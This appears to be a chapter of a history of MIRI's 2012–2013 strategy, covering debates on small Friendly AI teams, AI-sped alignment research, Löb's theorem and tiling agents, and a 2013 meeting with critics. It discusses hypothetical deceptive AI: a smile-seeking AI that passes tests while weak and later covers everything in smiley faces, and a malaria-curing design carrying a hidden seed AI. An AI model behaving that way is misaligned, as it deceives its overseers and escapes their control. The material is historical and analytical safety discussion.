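Yudkowsky thought philosophical problems were hard only because people were confused about them. Once the confusion was gone, he expected the answers to fit on a page or less. Dai pointed out that whether P equals NP, a famous open problem in computer science, is still a hard question even though its answer fits in a single bit. The hard part was knowing that an answer was right. Without the proofs that mathematicians have, philosophers can only gain confidence in an idea slowly, as people keep trying and failing to find flaws in it.

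Yudkowsky also did not accept that other philosophers' failures were much evidence about how he would do. Those who could not agree about free will seemed to him "entirely different sorts of creatures", who thought and approached problems differently. He made an exception for Gary Drescher, who had independently reached the same solution to free will. Yudkowsky said he would be nervous if Drescher had then spent decades failing at another problem with the methods Yudkowsky meant to use. Dai asked about the people who invented utilitarianism, Bayesian decision theory and Solomonoff induction, a mathematical ideal of prediction, all of whom had missed problems in their own ideas that others found later. Dai had also found what he thought were holes in Yudkowsky's work on metaethics and personal identity. He was afraid that Yudkowsky would get the answers wrong "while thinking that you've solved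 them correctly", not that he would fail and waste his donors' money.

Dai's argument is stronger. Yudkowsky may well have been a better philosopher than most, but people can feel that they have dissolved a confusion even when they are wrong, and an outside check is most useful when they can't tell the difference themselves.

Paul Christiano, who disagreed with Yudkowsky about much of this, doubted that anyone had to solve these problems beforehand to get a good outcome. He thought people could instead try to build AIs that pursued what their makers would have wanted if they had thought for longer, or that left people in control to make further choices. Most goals can be reached in several ways, he argued, and it would be surprising if every way required the same impossible step. Dai answered that the ideas of thinking for longer and remaining in control involve hard problems too, since an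 AI inevitably influences the choices people make. Christiano replied that people can achieve something without defining it formally.

Dai also feared that competition would leave careful people owning a shrinking share of the future, because others who cared less would already be using each new kind of AI while the careful were still working out how to keep control of it. He thought only a single dominant power could prevent this. Christiano found both Dai and Yudkowsky strangely confident. He observed that they agreed almost everybody would fail to solve the problem, and disagreed only about Yudkowsky's chances.

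Companies have since built very useful AIs that usually do what people ask, without waiting for philosophers to agree about ethics. This gives Christiano some support, but it is weaker evidence about the kind of AI Dai had in mind, which nobody could correct afterwards. Dai is not reassured, and complained in a later discussion that AI companies were worth trillions of dollars in total while their alignment teams had "virtually no professional philosophical oversight".

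### A team that could stop

Shulman's case for a small team allowed for the possibility that it would fail. He had written that one of the main reasons to organise such a team was to create one that could actually abandon a design it could not show to be safe, or "halt, melt, and catch fire", as Yudkowsky put it. Shulman added the condition that everything else about the team was as good as it could be. In a post that was partly a response, Dai asked what the point was of aiming for that outcome now if people could foresee that the team would never reach the standard of proof it needed.

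Being able to stop makes a project safer to start, but no more likely to succeed. It also doesn't resolve Legg's 2008 objection that if the project stopped, somebody else would build the first AGI.

It is also hard to know in advance whether a team would stop, as Dai had warned in *How can we ensure that a Friendly AI team will be sane*. One reader of that post noticed that the two things the Institute wanted conflict, because people who understand Friendly AI deeply enough to judge a design are likely to have become attached to being Friendly AI researchers. Another thought a team's worst lapses might matter more than its average, since somebody who reasons perfectly 99% of the time but has occasional fits of rage could be more dangerous than a steadier colleague who is slightly less rational.

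Several readers put more trust in procedures than in character. One cited a team writing software for NASA, whose testers had a semi-antagonistic relationship with its programmers. Another borrowed a method from publishing, in which two proofreaders check the same text separately and their results are compared. If the first finds 20 errors and the second finds 15, with 10 in common, then the first alone found 10 and the second alone found 5. The estimated number that both missed is 10 × 5 ÷ 10, or 5. If the two lists matched exactly, there would be good reason to think few errors were left.

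The estimate works only if the proofreaders miss errors independently. Another reader, citing a 1997 paper on software by Hatton, objected that separate teams' mistakes are not independent. Two Friendly AI teams recruited from LessWrong would probably share much of their philosophy. If both held the same mistaken idea about values, their reports could match and still be wrong.

Two readers disagreed about whether the world would give a careful team time for any of this. One expected that if the case for caution was correct, everyone but cranks would accept it as AI drew near, and nobody would fund the cranks to build AI without safeguards. The other gave a hypothetical example in which researchers finished the theory of Friendliness by 2050, and several governments could afford an unsafe AGI in 2090 but a Friendly one only in 2120. Those governments would be tempted not to wait the extra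 30 years, because the first to act might rule the world forever.

Muehlhauser did not think that MIRI or a successor could have a big lead even if it won. But he asked Dai whether it wouldn't be better to have an AI with "120 points" of safety effort than one with 40. It would be better if safety comes in degrees, but the 2004 policy was based on the assumption that it mostly does not, and that a nearly right goal could be as deadly as a wrong one. Muehlhauser's question is a good reason to do safety research whoever builds the AI, but it is a weaker reason to run an AI with 120 points of safety effort if 200 are needed.

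Secrecy would make the work even harder to check. Muehlhauser suggested in 2013 that one person could discreetly fund some versions of an FAI team, and Dai agreed that this was probably the best way to keep the results from being stolen. But a hidden team would struggle to attract talent, a single donor might not be able to pay for a large enough team, and a small team has fewer people to notice mistakes. Dai also wrote that a team that wanted to stay unnoticed would have to replace Yudkowsky, since most AGI researchers had probably heard of him by then.

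### A century of work in a month

Shulman made his speed argument in the summer of 2013, in a LessWrong discussion called *How does MIRI Know it Has a Medium Probability of Success?* For Yudkowsky, success most obviously meant building a Friendly AI, and he had said that nobody else seemed to be doing the work. A commenter called Furcas thought the world was probably doomed, but that if it survived, there was perhaps a 50% chance MIRI would have been valuable. Shulman strongly disagreed with this combination of views.

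He wrote that if 10 to 50 people could solve AI safety and build an AGI in less than 50 years, then 100 to 500 AIs that were not very superhuman, but ran 1,200 times faster than people, should be able to do it in under a month.

- **Speed.** At 1,200 times human speed, one month gives each AI 1,200 months of working time, which is a century. Fifty years of work takes about 15 days.
- **Numbers.** Fifty people working for 50 years do 2,500 years of work between them. In a month, 100 such AIs do 10,000 years of work, and 500 do 50,000.

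The AIs' speed alone is enough to support Shulman's conclusion, even if the extra AIs contribute nothing. This matters because some problems have to be solved in order, and adding workers does not help with those. The conclusion does assume that each AI is as good as the human researchers at every part of the job, and that the work seldom has to wait for anything slow, such as a physical experiment or a person's approval.

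Shulman called the point "strategy-swallowing". If people could do the work, AIs only somewhat better than people could do it too, and whoever had such AIs would not need the small team. He added that if a small group could solve the problem over a few decades, a large part of the AI community could do it much faster once it took the danger seriously. He expected that to become more likely as AI came visibly closer.

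The plan awkwardly requires a problem that is easy enough for a few dozen people to solve, yet too hard for the rest of the world, with far more people and eventually with AIs. Yudkowsky's answer was that the difference lay in care rather than size. He thought mainstream researchers were good at building huge, straightforward things but would fall into one of many deadly traps because they cared one or two orders of magnitude too little. If that is right, a small group might succeed where a large one fails. But Shulman doubted this claim about other people's character. He thought people such as Bill Gates and the AI researcher Peter Norvig knew about the risk, considered it too early to act, and would pay attention if they saw AGI coming.

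Dai replied that AIs might be unevenly talented. He could easily imagine one that was extremely good at achieving goals but useless at philosophy, including the questions about consciousness and decision theory that he thought a Friendly AI depended on. Such an AI would be much more help in building more powerful AIs than in building a Friendly one. Shulman suggested that it could predict what human philosophers would conclude, and that accurate predictions would be nearly as good as philosophy. Dai answered that an AI that could work out what Yudkowsky would think about a question in logic after a hundred years of undisturbed thought would probably already be superintelligent in many other ways, and therefore dangerous.

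Shulman then described smaller jobs an AI might do, such as finding a proof that a computer could check or predicting which of ten papers a researcher would find most useful. Dai objected that this left people doing much of the work, perhaps most of the philosophy, so he could not see how it would be finished in a month. Shulman admitted that his examples had been too narrow. He thought many small tasks could be chained together or done in parallel, with people checking samples. Technical skill could also be used to make AIs that were better at philosophy, or to complete a working emulation of a human brain, whose abilities would be less lopsided.

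Dai and Shulman agreed that competition was the greatest difficulty. Dai pointed out that other groups would use similar AIs to increase capability unless nations cooperated closely, in which case they could simply delay AGI and take as long as they needed. Shulman noted that in past technological arms races the follower had usually been more than a month behind. Dai accepted that a group with a large lead might find the approach useful, and that it was a fair argument against anyone who believed the world would die unless Yudkowsky's plan succeeded.

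Shulman had another reason to doubt that a dozen people could get ahead of the rest of the field. He said that before he stopped complaining, he would want to see a small MIRI team make two advances as important as Judea Pearl's causal networks, which had changed how AI researchers handle uncertainty and cause. He thought even a team as productive as Turing or Einstein would not have a high chance of completing a Friendly AI. Yudkowsky replied that MIRI should not reveal such advances to the public, though it might show them to a trusted expert. MIRI would therefore try to keep secret the evidence most likely to persuade an outsider. Shulman still thought MIRI was worth funding. He put its effect on the risk at less than 10%, but a 10% chance of preventing the catastrophe would be worth trillions of dollars, so a much smaller chance could justify a small organisation's budget.

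Shulman's idea is still discussed, although the plan it addressed has been abandoned. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) describes a current version, in which developers first build an AI that is expert at AI research, then have it solve alignment, and only then release an AGI. This approach is attractive because research is a narrower task than everything an AGI can do. The essay argues that it will not work either.

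So far, AI has sped up safety research by far less than 1,200 times. In *I underestimated safety research speedups from safe AI*, a researcher who studies the inner workings of neural networks estimated a recent gain of 1.5 to 2 times. Another 6 to 12 months of better tools might raise this to 3 to 5 times, even if the AIs themselves stopped improving. Much of that research consists of running experiments and looking at the measurements, which AIs can help with. The unevenness Dai predicted is also visible. AIs have become very good at finding proofs that a computer can check, but nobody has a comparable way to check an answer in philosophy. In *Wei Dai's Shortform*, Dai later wrote that early AI safety advocates had clearly been mistaken to neglect the possibility that nobody could solve alignment in time without a long pause in AI development.

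## The 2013 turn to publishable mathematics

Until late 2012 the Institute ran a conference, the Summit, taught rationality and did research. By the spring of 2013, under its new name, MIRI, it did only research. It had sold the Summit to Singularity University, which had first approached the Institute in late 2011. The teaching went to the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a separate nonprofit with its own funds, which Anna Salamon left the Institute to run. According to MIRI's *January 2013 Newsletter* (2013), most of the money from the Summit went into a special fund for Friendly AI researchers, separate from the budget for daily operations.

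MIRI spent dozens of hours between January and March 2013 deciding what kind of research to do, and consulted more than 20 outside advisers. It then chose to do less public outreach and concentrate on the mathematics of Friendly AI.

### Why mathematics

MIRI (2013) explained the decision in its strategy for the year. It doubted that more outreach would achieve much. The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford was already doing more of it, a new centre at Cambridge was starting, and MIRI could not match the prestige of either university. Muehlhauser confirmed in the outreach part of *2013 in Review* that MIRI had cut its outreach significantly, although it had found some indirect kinds cost-effective.

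MIRI also put less into papers explaining the risks of AI, because it had already written several and Bostrom's book was on the way. It still valued strategic research, meaning work on how AI would develop and what people could do about it, and Shulman was to spend nearly all of 2013 on it. But few people could do this work well, and newcomers struggled to catch up because nobody had clearly written down most of the existing analysis. Academics tended to ignore strategic research because it rested on assumptions many of them did not share.

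Mathematics avoided these difficulties. A mathematician could work on a clearly stated problem without caring about AI risk. Timothy Gowers, a Fields medalist, read and commented on a draft of one result within hours of MIRI posting it.

Wei Dai disputed part of this reasoning in September 2013. He found it fairly easy to write posts about strategy, and readers liked them. Muehlhauser thought that Yudkowsky, Shulman and Bostrom had already considered most of Dai's ideas. He wrote that discussions at MIRI's strategy meetings soon turned to unwritten arguments that Yudkowsky and Shulman had known for at least five years. Dai thought this was crazy, and Muehlhauser, who had tried for two years to get such arguments written down, did not disagree. Strategic research was therefore hard for outsiders partly because MIRI's own people had left so much of their thinking unwritten.

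MIRI classed an open question about Friendly AI as mathematics if people could already state it precisely, and as philosophy otherwise. How to extrapolate human values was a philosophy problem. MIRI hoped eventually to turn all such problems into mathematics, as Claude Shannon had done with information. In the meantime it would work on the problems that were already mathematical, because good philosophical research was harder to buy and less likely to interest academics.

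These are sensible reasons for a small research institute, but they favour problems that people can make progress on over the problems that matter most to the design of an AI. Much of the 2013 mathematics was about how an AI could keep its goals while rewriting itself. In 2004 Yudkowsky had called this the easiest of the three parts of Friendly AI. He had since found it much harder than he expected, but solving it would still not settle which goals to give the AI.

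The new strategy also relaxed the Institute's secrecy. In June 2012 Muehlhauser had compared parts of the technical agenda to the DNA sequence of a supervirus. In 2013 he wrote that MIRI was concentrating on Friendly AI research that was safe to publish. A theorem about what a program can prove about itself, for example, is of little use to someone trying to build an AGI quickly. The two statements are compatible if MIRI still meant to withhold whatever it considered dangerous.

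### The workshops

MIRI modelled its new approach on an experiment held from 11 to 18 November 2012, in which four people worked together on problems in logic and probability. They were Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano of the University of California, Berkeley, and Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász, who both worked at Google (MIRI, 2013). Five months earlier, Muehlhauser had mentioned Google as a company that might hire away a member of the Friendly AI team who knew dangerous things.

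The week was "surprisingly productive", so MIRI planned more workshops. It expected those after April to have four to eight participants and cost about $5,000 each, a third of the monthly cost of the Visiting Fellows programme. Muehlhauser's account in the research part of MIRI's *2013 in Review* shows that most were larger than expected.

| Workshop | Participants | Length | Main work |
|---|---|---|---|
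| November 2012 | 4 | 1 week | A logic that assigns probabilities to statements about its own probabilities |
| April 2013 | 12 | 3 weeks | As many open problems as possible |
| July 2013 | 8 | 1 week | Self-reflective agents |
| September 2013 | 11 | 1 week | Decision theory |
| November 2013, Oxford | 11 | 1 week | Self-reflective agents |
| December 2013 | 13 | 1 week | Self-reflective agents, written up in seven technical reports |

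Only five of the 12 people at the April workshop stayed for all three weeks. MIRI used the workshop partly to find out which problems were tractable and which researchers it might want to hire later. In its 2013 strategy, MIRI mentioned a shortage of funds for salaries, but gave more weight to the idea that a nonprofit should test its assumptions cheaply before committing. It could wait to hire until the workshops had shown what kind of researcher made progress on Friendly AI.

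The workshops were a better way of finding people than anything the Institute had tried before. Between June and December 2013, MIRI received 227 serious applications to attend. It judged 60 of the applicants promising, and 23 of those came to a workshop that year. MIRI had previously had little or no contact with about half of the 23. It had also published a list of recommended courses, whereas the 2004 requirements page had described how exceptional people had to be. Nate Soares used the list to learn enough mathematics to attend a workshop within the year.

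This supports the view that secrecy and vague descriptions of the work had driven potential recruits away from the Institute. But MIRI was now asking much less of people, since a visitor could spend a week on a logic problem without committing to MIRI's mission or promising to keep its secrets.

The researchers who attended in 2013 were less accomplished than the superhero mathematicians described in the 2012 proposal. Fifteen of the 35 had PhDs, and three held a university post of assistant professor or above. Almost all were under 30 and had published little. Muehlhauser wanted more experienced people, who would know related results and how to write for journals. Perhaps the most common complaint he heard from top researchers was that MIRI's work was too informal or unclear to be worth the effort of understanding.

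At the end of 2013 MIRI had five full-time staff, and Yudkowsky was the only researcher among them. The workshops soon led to appointments. MIRI's *Research Updates* (2014), published that March, announced four new researchers, two of them to work on Friendly AI.

### Löb's theorem

MIRI most often used the Löbian obstacle to explain its mathematics. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff had worked on this problem in the summer of 2009. Yudkowsky brought a draft paper about it to the April workshop, rewrote much of the draft in response to what happened there, and published the paper in June 2013.

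They wanted to describe an AI that approves a successor much like itself, which approves another, and so on, all with the same goals. They called such AIs tiling agents, because the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor. They studied agents that act only on mathematical proof, because small risks add up when an AI modifies itself many times. If each of a million changes has an independent one-in-a-million chance of ruining the AI's goals, the chance that the goals survive is (1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000, or about 37%. Testing can seldom show that the risk from a change is less than one in a million. A proof does not add a new risk at each step, provided its axioms are true.

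The difficulty comes from a theorem that the logician Martin Löb proved in 1955. Let T be a formal system, such as Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers. Proofs can be coded as numbers, so T can also be used to reason about its own proofs. Write □φ for "there is a proof of φ in T". The theorem is:

If T proves (□φ → φ), then T proves φ.

Löb's theorem means that a formal system T can prove "if φ has a proof, then φ is true" only for statements φ that it can already prove, though one might expect a sensible system to prove it for every φ. The proof uses a self-referential sentence, L, defined as "if L has a proof, then φ". Assume that T proves □φ → φ, where □φ means "φ has a proof in T".

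1. Suppose L has a proof. T can then also prove that L has a proof, and combining the two gives a proof of φ. So if L has a proof, φ has a proof.
2. By the assumption, if φ has a proof, φ is true. So if L has a proof, φ is true.
3. But that is the sentence L, and T has just proved it.
4. Since L has a proof, step 2 gives φ.

If φ is the false statement 0 = 1, then □φ → φ means that T never proves 0 = 1. If T could prove this, then by Löb's theorem it would also prove 0 = 1. This is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency.

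### Why a parent cannot simply trust its successor

Imagine a program that controls the gates of a dam. It may choose a setting only after proving in T that the setting will not flood the town downstream. It is considering whether to hand over to a successor that follows the same rule and uses the same axioms, but finds proofs much faster. The parent has proved that setting 3 is safe and has found no proof about setting 7. It might reason as follows:

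1. The successor will choose setting 7 only if it finds a proof in T that setting 7 is safe. (The parent can confirm this by reading the successor's code.)
2. So if the successor chooses setting 7, such a proof exists.
3. So if the successor chooses setting 7, setting 7 is safe.

The third step, which most people would accept without a thought, requires the parent to prove (□φ → φ), where φ is "setting 7 is safe". The parent can prove this only if it can prove φ. Setting 3 isn't a problem, because the parent can already prove that setting 3 is safe. To approve the successor this way, the parent would need its own proof about every setting the successor might choose. It would then have done all the successor's reasoning in advance, and there would be no reason to build a faster successor.

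If a programmer adds an axiom that everything the system proves is true, including what it proves using the new axiom, the system can prove □φ → φ for every φ. By Löb's theorem, it then proves every statement, including that setting 7 is safe when it would flood the town.

Alternatively, the parent could use a stronger system than its successor. If the parent uses T plus an axiom that proofs in T are reliable, and the successor uses plain T, the parent can complete step 3. But the successor would need a system weaker than T for its own successor, so an AI meant to improve itself would have to weaken its mathematical reasoning with each generation. However strong the first system is, this can continue for only finitely many generations.

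### What the papers achieved

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's paper gave two ways around the obstacle, both with strange side effects. The first is an endless sequence of systems, each of which trusts the next. To keep the sequence consistent, each act of trust depends on a condition that the system can check for any particular number but cannot prove for all numbers. In their example, the condition is that the number does not encode a proof of a contradiction in standard set theory. The systems stay equally strong along the sequence, but an agent that reasons this way concludes that standard set theory is inconsistent, which almost no mathematician believes.

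The second method, which Benja Fallenstein developed at the April workshop, uses a number k whose value the agent does not know. The agent trusts its successor's proofs as long as k is above zero, and k falls by one with each generation. People outside the system know that k can be arbitrarily large, so the chain of successors can be arbitrarily long. But it isn't clear what k would mean to the agent, or why a rational agent would believe in it.

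The paper went on to agents that learn about the world through sensors, and it was much less successful with probability. Its agent had to observe every uncertain quantity before acting, so it could not weigh risks in the ordinary way. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also had no good rule for how hard such an agent should try. Suppose it needs an expected score of at least 2 × 10^15 and finds an action worth 10^16. It could take that action with 30% probability, do nothing with 60%, and destroy 10^16 worth of value with 10%. Its expected score would be (0.3 − 0.1) × 10^16 = 2 × 10^15, which is just enough. An agent that instead accepts any improvement on its current plan can settle for too little. If it is meant to save humanity from an asteroid, but the first plan it finds is to save a thousand people and then shut down, it may carry out that plan.

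The November 2012 workshop had produced a possible approach based on probability. In 1936 the logician Alfred Tarski published a proof that a sufficiently rich formal language cannot define truth for its own sentences. Christiano and his colleagues found that a system can avoid this limit by assigning probabilities to its own sentences, if it allows for tiny errors in its beliefs about those probabilities. They did not yet know how to build an agent on such a system.

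Another group found a use for Löb's theorem. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), which came out of the April workshop, is about two programs that can read each other's code. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by betraying the other, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. A program called FairBot cooperates if and only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, although it might seem that each would wait forever for the other. Peano arithmetic can prove that if there is a proof that both cooperate, each will find it and cooperate. This is (□φ → φ), where φ is "both cooperate", so by Löb's theorem φ has a proof, and they cooperate. The mathematician Lionel Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, calls the theorem deeply surprising. FairBot also never cooperates with a program that betrays it,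 provided that Peano arithmetic proves only true facts about the programs.

Muehlhauser had the impression that MIRI published about as much progress on Friendly AI in 2013 as in 2000 to 2012 combined. He added that, counting unpublished work, Yudkowsky alone had made far more progress in those earlier years than MIRI and its workshops made in 2013. Outsiders have only Muehlhauser's word for that unpublished progress, although some of the 2013 work did come from the earlier period, including the first of the two ways around the Löbian obstacle.

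### How far this was from a Friendly AI

A reader of the draft doubted that the model had much to do with real AI. The reader wrote that one could equally well model a self-improving AI as the Chinese economy or as a chess program that adjusts its own settings, and expected that spreading concern for global welfare would reduce the danger more efficiently. Another participant answered that nobody could show that any of these systems would stay safe, and that proving that even one kind of self-modification preserved some property would be a large step forward.

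Yudkowsky agreed that a realistic AI would work very differently. But he argued that someone who cannot say how to play perfect chess with unlimited computing power is confused about chess, and has no hope of writing a program that plays well on a real computer. He admitted that he could not be certain the comparison held for self-modifying AI.

The comparison has not held up well so far. The strongest AIs today are large neural networks that learn from data and do not choose their actions by proving theorems. Their developers decide whether to replace them with a new version mainly by testing it. The paper's argument against relying on tests still applies, but the paper offers no alternative. Developers have also built very capable AIs without solving the problem, as Yudkowsky had feared careless builders would.

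Researchers have still not removed the obstacle. In 2013 Stuart Armstrong pointed out that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. In *Understanding Trust* (2025), Demski, Hsia and Rapoport sketched some basic results for agents that reason this way. One of their proofs relies on an assumption they called "bold and unjustifiable", that the agent's separate decisions already fit together well. They wrote that such theorems have a long way to go before they can give significant practical advice. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that an AI cannot fully certify its successor and requires only approximate trust over a limited period. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) still cites Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's paper among the work on how an agent can verify a more capable successor.

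The mathematics was a real contribution to logic but advanced the plan only a little. In 2004 the Institute had decided not to start building an AI until it had proof that the result would be good. By 2013 it could precisely state one of the problems in its way and had two partial solutions, neither of which was suitable for use in an AI.

### Whether MIRI would build the AI

Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky both wanted MIRI to work on mathematics in 2013, but for different reasons. In the October conversation that Open Philanthropy published, Muehlhauser explained that his own expectations about how AI would develop were more spread out, while Yudkowsky was more confident.

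In a LessWrong discussion that year, Muehlhauser agreed with a reader that MIRI's strategy did not depend on whether MIRI ever built an AI. He doubted that the most likely path to success involved MIRI, or any successor, building most of a Friendly AI. He wanted humanity to have more research ready when AGI was clearly close, no matter who used that research. He also thought technical problems attracted brilliant young people who might later turn to strategy. Christiano, for example, had come to the subject through a puzzle about using cryptography to confine an AI, and had then spent more than 200 hours talking to Shulman.

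Muehlhauser also expected to answer some strategic questions by making the attempt, including which problems were too dangerous to discuss in public. He told Dai that if Friendly AI proved less subtle than Yudkowsky expected, MIRI might be able to call in Google to help with most of it. The Institute had originally wanted to be first because it did not trust other builders, but its executive director was now considering one of them as a partner.

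But Muehlhauser wrote that MIRI might still have to try to build Friendly AI itself if no bigger and better-funded organisation would. The better-funded ones did not seem to him to be taking the problem seriously, and he expected at least a few of them to change, though not particularly quickly. He thought MIRI and its allies might be the only hope if AGI came "surprisingly soon", by which he meant in about 20 years. This fits the purpose MIRI gave on its tax returns from 2013, to implement a smarter-than-human intelligence itself "as necessary".

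Yudkowsky still saw building a Friendly AI as MIRI's central aim. He defined success as building one, and wrote in *How does MIRI Know it Has a Medium Probability of Success?* that it would be "very dangerous" for MIRI to organise itself in any way that did not involve trying to do so. He thought people who saw themselves as ethicists with a duty to lecture others were very unlikely to face the hardest problems. But he would not consider his life wasted if someone else continued the work after MIRI had ceased to exist.

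Yudkowsky developed this argument in an exchange with Shulman about where donors should put their money. He distrusted any plan that relied on somebody else performing a miracle. He expected success to come by a route nobody had foreseen, and thought only people who had worked directly on the hardest part would still be around to notice it. Someone, probably Shulman, replied by asking which he would have preferred in 1960: ten smart people trying to build a Friendly AI until 1980, or a billion dollars and a large movement starting in 1990, closer to the arrival of AI. Yudkowsky said he would rather have both, and that he had supported diverting some resources to CFAR until it was established.

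Yudkowsky's argument is a good reason to work on the hardest problems, but it doesn't show that MIRI had to run the finished AI. Mathematicians can work on those problems and let others use the answers. His argument is stronger as a claim about motivation, and Muehlhauser had noticed something similar at the workshops. He thought many of the problems could pass as ordinary questions in logic or economics, and he had found earlier academic work related to every problem Yudkowsky had described. But the people who made the most new progress kept Friendly AI in mind as they worked, while others could spend all day on something that looked very close to it but was of no use.

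The disagreement had little effect on what MIRI did in 2013, because both men wanted to spend its money on workshops, open problems and eventually researchers, whether the resulting theory was for MIRI's own AI or somebody else's. They would have had to settle the question only if the theory had been ready to use.

By the end of the year MIRI had stopped looking for programmers and no longer kept its whole technical agenda private. Luke Muehlhauser, its executive director, no longer thought MIRI would probably be the one to build the AI. Yudkowsky still intended to try, and Muehlhauser still wanted to be able to if nobody better placed would.

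## The October 2013 argument over who would use the research

On 27 October 2013 Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser met three critics of MIRI's strategy: Karnofsky; Jacob Steinhardt, a graduate student in computer science at Stanford; and Dario Amodei, then a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics there. Karnofsky had called the meeting because the three critics kept complaining to each other about MIRI without really knowing what it was doing or why. MIRI (2014) published a summary of the disagreements and a 62-page transcript. MIRI had edited and paraphrased the transcript, so the quotations here may not be the speakers' exact words.

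Karnofsky asked whether MIRI should think mainly about building its own Friendly AI, perhaps with another organisation, or about "putting out public goods", results that anyone could use. Yudkowsky had given most of his answer a moment earlier. He said Friendly AI did not necessarily have to come from "MIRI's basement", but it would have to come from a project that was, from the start, far more concerned about safety than any that existed. He had never had much hope of going to some random AGI project 30 years later, just before it destroyed the world, and giving it results to make its AI safe. He knew of no technique for turning a powerful AI made of arbitrary parts into a Friendly one, and he wasn't counting on one, though it might exist.

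This was a limited concession, because Yudkowsky would let somebody else build the AI only if they shared his concern and designed it accordingly. He knew of no such project, so MIRI would have to become one or help create one.

Muehlhauser raised the doubt he had shared with Dai the month before, that a nonprofit could hardly finish before the rest of the world built an AGI. Yudkowsky replied that he didn't really think in those terms, and that he saw the problem and tried to pull resources toward it. He didn't estimate MIRI's chances of finishing first, although the original argument for building an AI had depended on them.

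### Where safety has to enter the design

Muehlhauser compared the problem to autopilot software. Engineers who need guarantees about what a system will do choose a different architecture from engineers who just want it to work with the least effort. He thought the fastest route to AGI was probably "some massive kluge of machine learning and narrow AI algorithms", which nobody would choose if they had thought about safety from the beginning.

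Steinhardt was less convinced that safety had to come first. He thought that the more technical research people did on safety, the later in a project they could add it. Building it in from the start would take the least research but far more outreach, since somebody would have to persuade the builders before they began.

Amodei asked where the danger would come from. Nobody could follow how the perceptual systems of the time sorted images internally, and their makers had not designed them for safety, but he doubted that an AI would be dangerous just because it contained one. If somebody put 80 modules together like Lego bricks, he asked, at what level would they have to start thinking about the AI's goals?

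Yudkowsky thought some parts of a Friendly AI needed less rigour than others. Nobody would need to care how a component found mathematical proofs, for example, provided it was not a hostile superintelligence that could break out and destroy the rest of the system. He worried about the parts that choose actions, and most of all about the parts that modify the AI, because one mistake there could permanently change its purpose. Starting with a Friendly design would let a team know where it could safely be less careful. He thought a team that started with a finished AI might have some useful components to offer, but probably could not add Friendliness to the whole system.

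### Amodei's vision system

Amodei asked Yudkowsky to suppose that somebody, probably Google "maybe within 10 or 20 years", builds a vision system roughly as good as the human visual cortex. The system would be statistical, something like a neural network, and customers could use it to fly a plane or steer a robot. Amodei asked whether Yudkowsky would be comfortable putting it in a Friendly AI.

Yudkowsky was "basically happy" with a system that only described what it saw and made no decisions, if people understood its learning algorithm. He would be more nervous about an AI that used a movement-control algorithm to control its own thinking, or about a soup of evolving programs that sometimes broke out of containment. Amodei said Google was unlikely to build anything like that, if only because it would be bad design. Yudkowsky agreed that almost no modern AI fitted the description, except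 perhaps Eurisko, which had been his own model of AI in the 1990s. But he would worry much more about present-day algorithms if somebody ran them on a computer the size of the moon.

So the two men agreed about the vision system but drew different lessons from it. Amodei took it as evidence that an AI could contain large parts that nobody fully understood and still be safe. Yudkowsky accepted it only because it made no decisions. In many of today's strongest AIs, one large network interprets an image, reasons about it and chooses what to do next, so his approval would not extend to them.

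### What ten thousand tests can show

Steinhardt had the impression that Yudkowsky distrusted all statistical guarantees. Yudkowsky said he trusted them, but only for what they actually guaranteed. If someone drew 1,000 times from a barrel whose contents did not change, and every draw was good, he was happy to put the chance of a bad next draw at less than about one in a thousand. Laplace's rule of succession gives nearly the same answer. If every failure rate was equally likely beforehand, the chance of failure after *n* successes in a row is 1/(*n* + 2), or 1/1,002 here. But this estimate applies only to draws from the same barrel, and an AI that behaves well in 10,000 simulations and then acts in the real world is drawing from a different one.

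He again used the example of an AI with the goal of producing smiles that eventually covers everything with smiley faces. While the AI is weak, it can produce smiles only by making people happy, so it passes every test until it is powerful enough to make smiley faces directly.

Steinhardt called this "an extraordinarily dysfunctional AI". It would need a detailed understanding of people to make them happy so many times, and he and Amodei found it strange that its goal would still be so crude. Steinhardt added that the world changes constantly, so an AI that could not cope with change would fail long before it became superintelligent. Yudkowsky replied that the AI understood the difference between happiness and a smile perfectly well, and that the programmers had misunderstood the AI because they had looked only at its behaviour.

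He then explained why he thought an AI's goals were more fragile than its beliefs. If an AI believes that things fall upward, its predictions fail, and its healthy parts can detect the mistake. If something alters a tenth of its goals, no prediction fails and the other nine-tenths can't detect the change, because "reality doesn't bite back". Amodei suggested that many potentially world-ending AIs might first form false beliefs about the world and so never become a threat. Yudkowsky agreed that an AI has to work to be safe, but saw no reason why an unsafe AI couldn't work. This is a good answer to Steinhardt's point about change, because that point gives a reason to expect AIs to be competent but not to be well-meaning.

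Amodei asked whether the difficulty of the problem was a reason to try harder for formal proofs or to give up on them and think statistically. Steinhardt favoured statistics. Yudkowsky did not believe tests could show even a 90% chance that a superintelligence would behave well. If they could, he thought, a little more work would raise the chance to 99.99999%. He wanted proofs about how the AI reasons and changes itself, and agreed that the outside world was too uncertain for proofs.

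In his essay *A Fervent Defense of Frequentist Statistics*, Steinhardt explained statistical guarantees that hold even when the future does not resemble the past. Someone who sees other people's bets before each horse race can follow a rule that does almost as well overall as the best of them, whichever horses win. If a bettor loses between 0 and 1 on each race, a standard bound on the average shortfall is √(ln *N* / 2*T*), where *N* is the number of other people and *T* is the number of races. With a billion people and 10,000 races, this is about 0.03.

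But 0.03 a race still allows more than 300 losses beyond the best bettor's over 10,000 races, and Yudkowsky was afraid of a single loss that nobody could recover from. In the comments he asked how such a method would deal with the AI whose goal was smiles. Steinhardt sketched an AI that could always ask its programmers for a small fixed penalty, so it would ask when seriously uncertain and otherwise act alone. Yudkowsky's own rough idea was also an AI that asks its programmers about ambiguities in its goals, and neither man had worked out the details.

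### Precautions added one at a time

If safety can come late, developers should be able to add precautions to an AI that already works. Amodei suggested several, including tools for printing out the AI's internal state and limits on how much it could remember between tasks. Yudkowsky asked him to imagine a team that wants a cure for malaria. The AI supplies a design for making the necessary proteins. The design also contains a small seed AI, labeled "malaria curing efficiency modulator". The explanation is too hard to follow, so the team goes ahead with the design.

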